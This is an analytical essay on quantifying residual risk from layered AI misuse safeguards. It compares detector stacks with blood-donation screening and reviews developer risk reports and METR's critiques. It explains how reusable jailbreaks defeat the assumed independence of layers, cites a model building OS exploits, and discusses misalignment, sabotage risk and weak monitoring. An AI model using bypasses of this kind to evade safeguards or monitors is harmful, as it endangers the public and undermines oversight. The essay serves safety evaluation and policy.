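| Stack | Caught a day | False flags a day | B is 10 × C | B is 10,000 × C | B is 10 million × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
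| Cheap screen and classifier | 90 | 500 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| The same, plus a human reviewer | 81 | 5 | 80.5 | 81 | 81 |
| Three independent detectors, OR rule | 99.9 | 297,007 | −29,601 | 70 | 99.9 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 9,999,900 | −999,890 | −900 | 99 |

No stack is best in every column. The human reviewer helps when the action is closing an account, where a false flag does a tenth as much harm as a correct flag does good. When the action is refusing a single answer, the reviewer does more harm than good, because they add one miss for about every 55 false flags they remove. In the last column, refusing everything beats both versions of the cascade. The parallel stack does slightly better than refusing everything, but that result assumes its three detectors err independently.

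Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the curves for treating everybody and treating nobody. People who disagree about how to weigh missed cases against false alarms can then each read the result at their own threshold.

Published figures sometimes allow such a comparison. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how two of OpenAI's models handled biology requests with their safeguards in place.

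| Model | Refused, of requests that SecureBio wanted refused | Allowed, of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra, the newer model, looks much safer than Sol, but it also refused nearly five times as many benign requests. If 1 biology request in 1,000 were harmful, Astra would stop 167 more harmful requests per million than Sol and refuse about 37,000 more benign ones. Its net benefit would be higher only if stopping one harmful request were worth more than avoiding about 220 wrongful refusals. Most people would probably accept that exchange when the harmful request is for help with a pathogen. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold would be about 22,000 wrongful refusals.

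### Blood donation

Blood services screen for HIV in layers, with a stated residual risk. Staff first ask donors about recent behaviour that could have exposed them to the virus, and turn some donors away. Laboratories then run two tests on each donation, one for antibodies to the virus and a nucleic-acid test for its genetic material. A positive result on either test is enough to discard the blood, so the layers follow the OR rule.

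Neither test works immediately after infection. The body takes weeks to produce enough antibodies to detect, and the virus needs several days to multiply before its genetic material shows up. The infectious window is the time when a donor's blood can transmit HIV but the tests can't yet find it. If people donate at times unrelated to when they were infected, then

risk per donation = incidence × length of the window

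where incidence is the rate of new infections among donors. Schreiber, Busch and colleagues (1996), in *The Risk of Transfusion-Transmitted Viral Infections*, used an incidence of 3.37 per 100,000 donors a year and a window of 22 days for the antibody tests then in use. Multiplying the incidence by 22/365 gives a risk of 1 in 493,000. Nucleic-acid tests on pooled samples shorten the window to about 9 days, which at the same incidence would reduce the risk to 1 in 1.2 million. Zou, Dorsey and colleagues (2010) estimated 1 in 1.47 million for donations to the American Red Cross after those tests came into use, and American estimates since then have stayed between about 1 in 1 million and 1 in 3 million.

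At a risk of 1 in 1.47 million per donation, a country that collects 10 million donations a year would expect about seven infectious ones to get through. Few people refuse a transfusion they need because of that risk. The harm from each miss is also limited, since one donation goes to a few patients at most and HIV is now treatable.

The window period is a shared cause of misses in all the laboratory tests. A donor infected five days ago has too few antibodies for one test to detect and too little virus for the other. Multiplying the two tests' miss rates would therefore greatly underestimate how often both miss an infection, and a third test on the same blood would help only if it could detect infection earlier. The donor questions differ because they concern exposure, which comes before any sign in the blood. American rules make donors wait three months after certain risks, much longer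 than the window period.

Blood services can estimate the risk because they can measure both factors. A regular donor who tests positive after an earlier negative result must have been infected in between, so counting such donors gives the incidence. Researchers have measured the window by testing series of samples from newly infected people. Although viruses mutate, the estimate doesn't have to allow for an adversary who chooses the donors or studies the tests to evade them.

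Donors' behaviour can still make the estimate of remaining risk inaccurate. Someone who donates to get a free HIV test after a risky encounter is more likely than other donors to be in the window period, when tests cannot yet detect an infection, and drugs that suppress the virus can make an infection harder to detect. These are modest corrections to a known quantity. An AI developer has no equivalent of the incidence or the window, because the number of harmful exchanges is uncertain and the kinds of request that every detector misses change as attackers search for them.

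### The argument that an attacker needs many answers

In OpenAI's threat model for biological and chemical weapons, a single response that gets past one layer is a limited concern because an attacker "would likely need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". The company therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make repeated help harder to get. It presents the need for such help as a hypothesis.

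Suppose a project needs 20 harmful answers and the stack misses 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 20 requests get through at the first attempt is 0.1²⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion, so even a mediocre stack would almost certainly block at least one of them.

That number applies only to an attacker who gives up at the first refusal. One who rephrases and tries again needs 10 requests per answer on average, or 200 in all, and the stack blocks about 180 of them. At $5 per banned account, the attack would cost about $900. The argument therefore depends much more on bans and identity checks than on the multiplication.

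The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. An attacker who has found a reusable bypass can use it for every answer. If q is the probability that an attacker holds one, then

chance of getting all 20 answers = q + (1 − q) × 0.1²⁰

which is q for all practical purposes. If the 10% miss rate is due entirely to one attacker in ten who has a perfect bypass, the chance of getting all 20 answers is 10%, the same as for one answer. The bypass needn't be perfect either. One that works 95% of the time gets all 20 answers without a single refusal 36% of the time. Dung and Mai make the equivalent calculation for safeguards instead of steps. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

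OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and it addressed those jailbreaks. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

An attacker's need for many answers still helps the defender if the attacker has to collect them over time. Someone troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, for example, has to run an experiment, see it fail and come back with a new question, perhaps weeks later. If the developer fixes each bypass within days, the attacker will need several bypasses. Each return also gives account-level monitoring another chance to detect a pattern. These advantages disappear if the attacker can ask all their questions in one afternoon, or if nobody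 notices the bypass.

Attackers need fewer successful bypasses as models need less guidance. In a supervised test, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours, starting from little more than an initial instruction. An attacker who could get the model to do the same would need one successful bypass and very little troubleshooting. For cybersecurity, OpenAI doesn't use the argument that attackers must succeed at many steps. Its threat model there explicitly includes reusable jailbreaks and harmful projects split into innocent-looking parts.

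For a catastrophe, it is sensible to measure risk per attacker project. The yearly residual risk is the number of serious projects a year, times the chance that one gets a working bypass and keeps it long enough, times the chance that the project then succeeds, times the harm. The miss rate per exchange is not one of these factors. As an invented example, if there are 5 serious projects a year, each with a 2% chance of getting and keeping a bypass and then a 10% chance of succeeding, the yearly chance of disaster is about 1%.

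### How developers and outsiders judge the risk

Developers mostly state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's leadership judged Astra's safeguards "sufficient" for public release, based on an internal report that the company has published only in summary. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

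Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the same question into a series of claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly. Another is that, if it does, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. To combine the two, a reader needs a number for each phrase. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 80%, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe is 0.2%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is about 2.3%, more than ten times as high.

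Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that report for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that the public version omits, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

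Their review was limited too, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, however, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers had much more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

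The reason a risk estimate is low matters as much as the estimate itself. If the risk is low because a model can't do much damage, the safeguards have hardly been tested, and the estimate won't hold for a more capable model. In the residual-risk formula, if a new model makes each miss ten times as harmful, the joint miss rate must fall to a tenth of its previous value to keep the risk the same.

Amodei applied this reasoning to misuse in November 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for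 AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that this delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

The pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes judge the remaining risk too high and accept the commercial cost. But the passage gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't check whether the classifiers meet it when releases resume.

### Numerical tolerances

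Some other industries have numerical limits on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented disaster's 3.6% yearly chance would be about 180 times that limit, even if it killed only 50 people.

AI safety frameworks quantify things other than acceptable risk. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. The company's system card gives numerical thresholds for capability. One is a score of 31% on a set of virology questions, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. Such thresholds help determine when a model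 needs strong safeguards, but they don't specify how often those safeguards may fail.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) similarly requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, allow a safety margin, and justify their decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no numerical tolerance and lets companies choose the acceptable level.

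There is a reasonable case against demanding numbers now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that others could verify. A precise figure based on guesses could give false comfort. But a judgement of "sufficient" can also rest on guesses, which are harder to see. If a developer publishes a range for each factor in the formula, critics have something specific to dispute, even if the range is wide.

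### When a developer can give a number

A numerical claim about risk needs to define the harm, the unit and the period. Even a risk of 1 in 10 million per exchange means one event a day on average if there are 10 million exchanges a day. The tolerance should be set before the measurements, preferably by somebody who doesn't profit from the release. Otherwise the developer can choose a limit that the stack already meets.

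The number of harmful cases and the joint miss rate must both be measured. Measuring the miss rate requires testing the whole stack on cases like those it will face, and a low rate takes many cases to estimate. Figures for single layers aren't enough. Böttcher and colleagues note that makers of medical tests typically don't report dependence between tests, and buyers of AI detectors typically lack this information too. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce the correlation between them, which is sensible but doesn't by itself make them independent.

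A claim about deliberate misuse must also specify which attackers it covers and when it stops applying. A developer might be able to show that testers with a given level of skill and access found no reusable bypass in 2,000 hours. That result supports a claim only about similar attackers, and only while the stack, the model and the known methods of attack stay much the same, because attackers who adapt their search can find a rare miss and exploit it repeatedly.

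Frequent, limited harms come closest to meeting these conditions. A company can count scams or accidental deletions by its agents, measure how many its stack misses and compare the resulting harm with a limit, much as a blood service does. Accidental deletions are easier because nobody is trying to hide them from the detectors. For catastrophes, a developer can realistically make a convincing numerical claim mainly while the model is too weak to cause one, because the argument then holds even if every detector fails. Once the model is capable of causing one, the developer can measure how much time, skill and money it takes to break the stack, and withhold the model if it takes too little.
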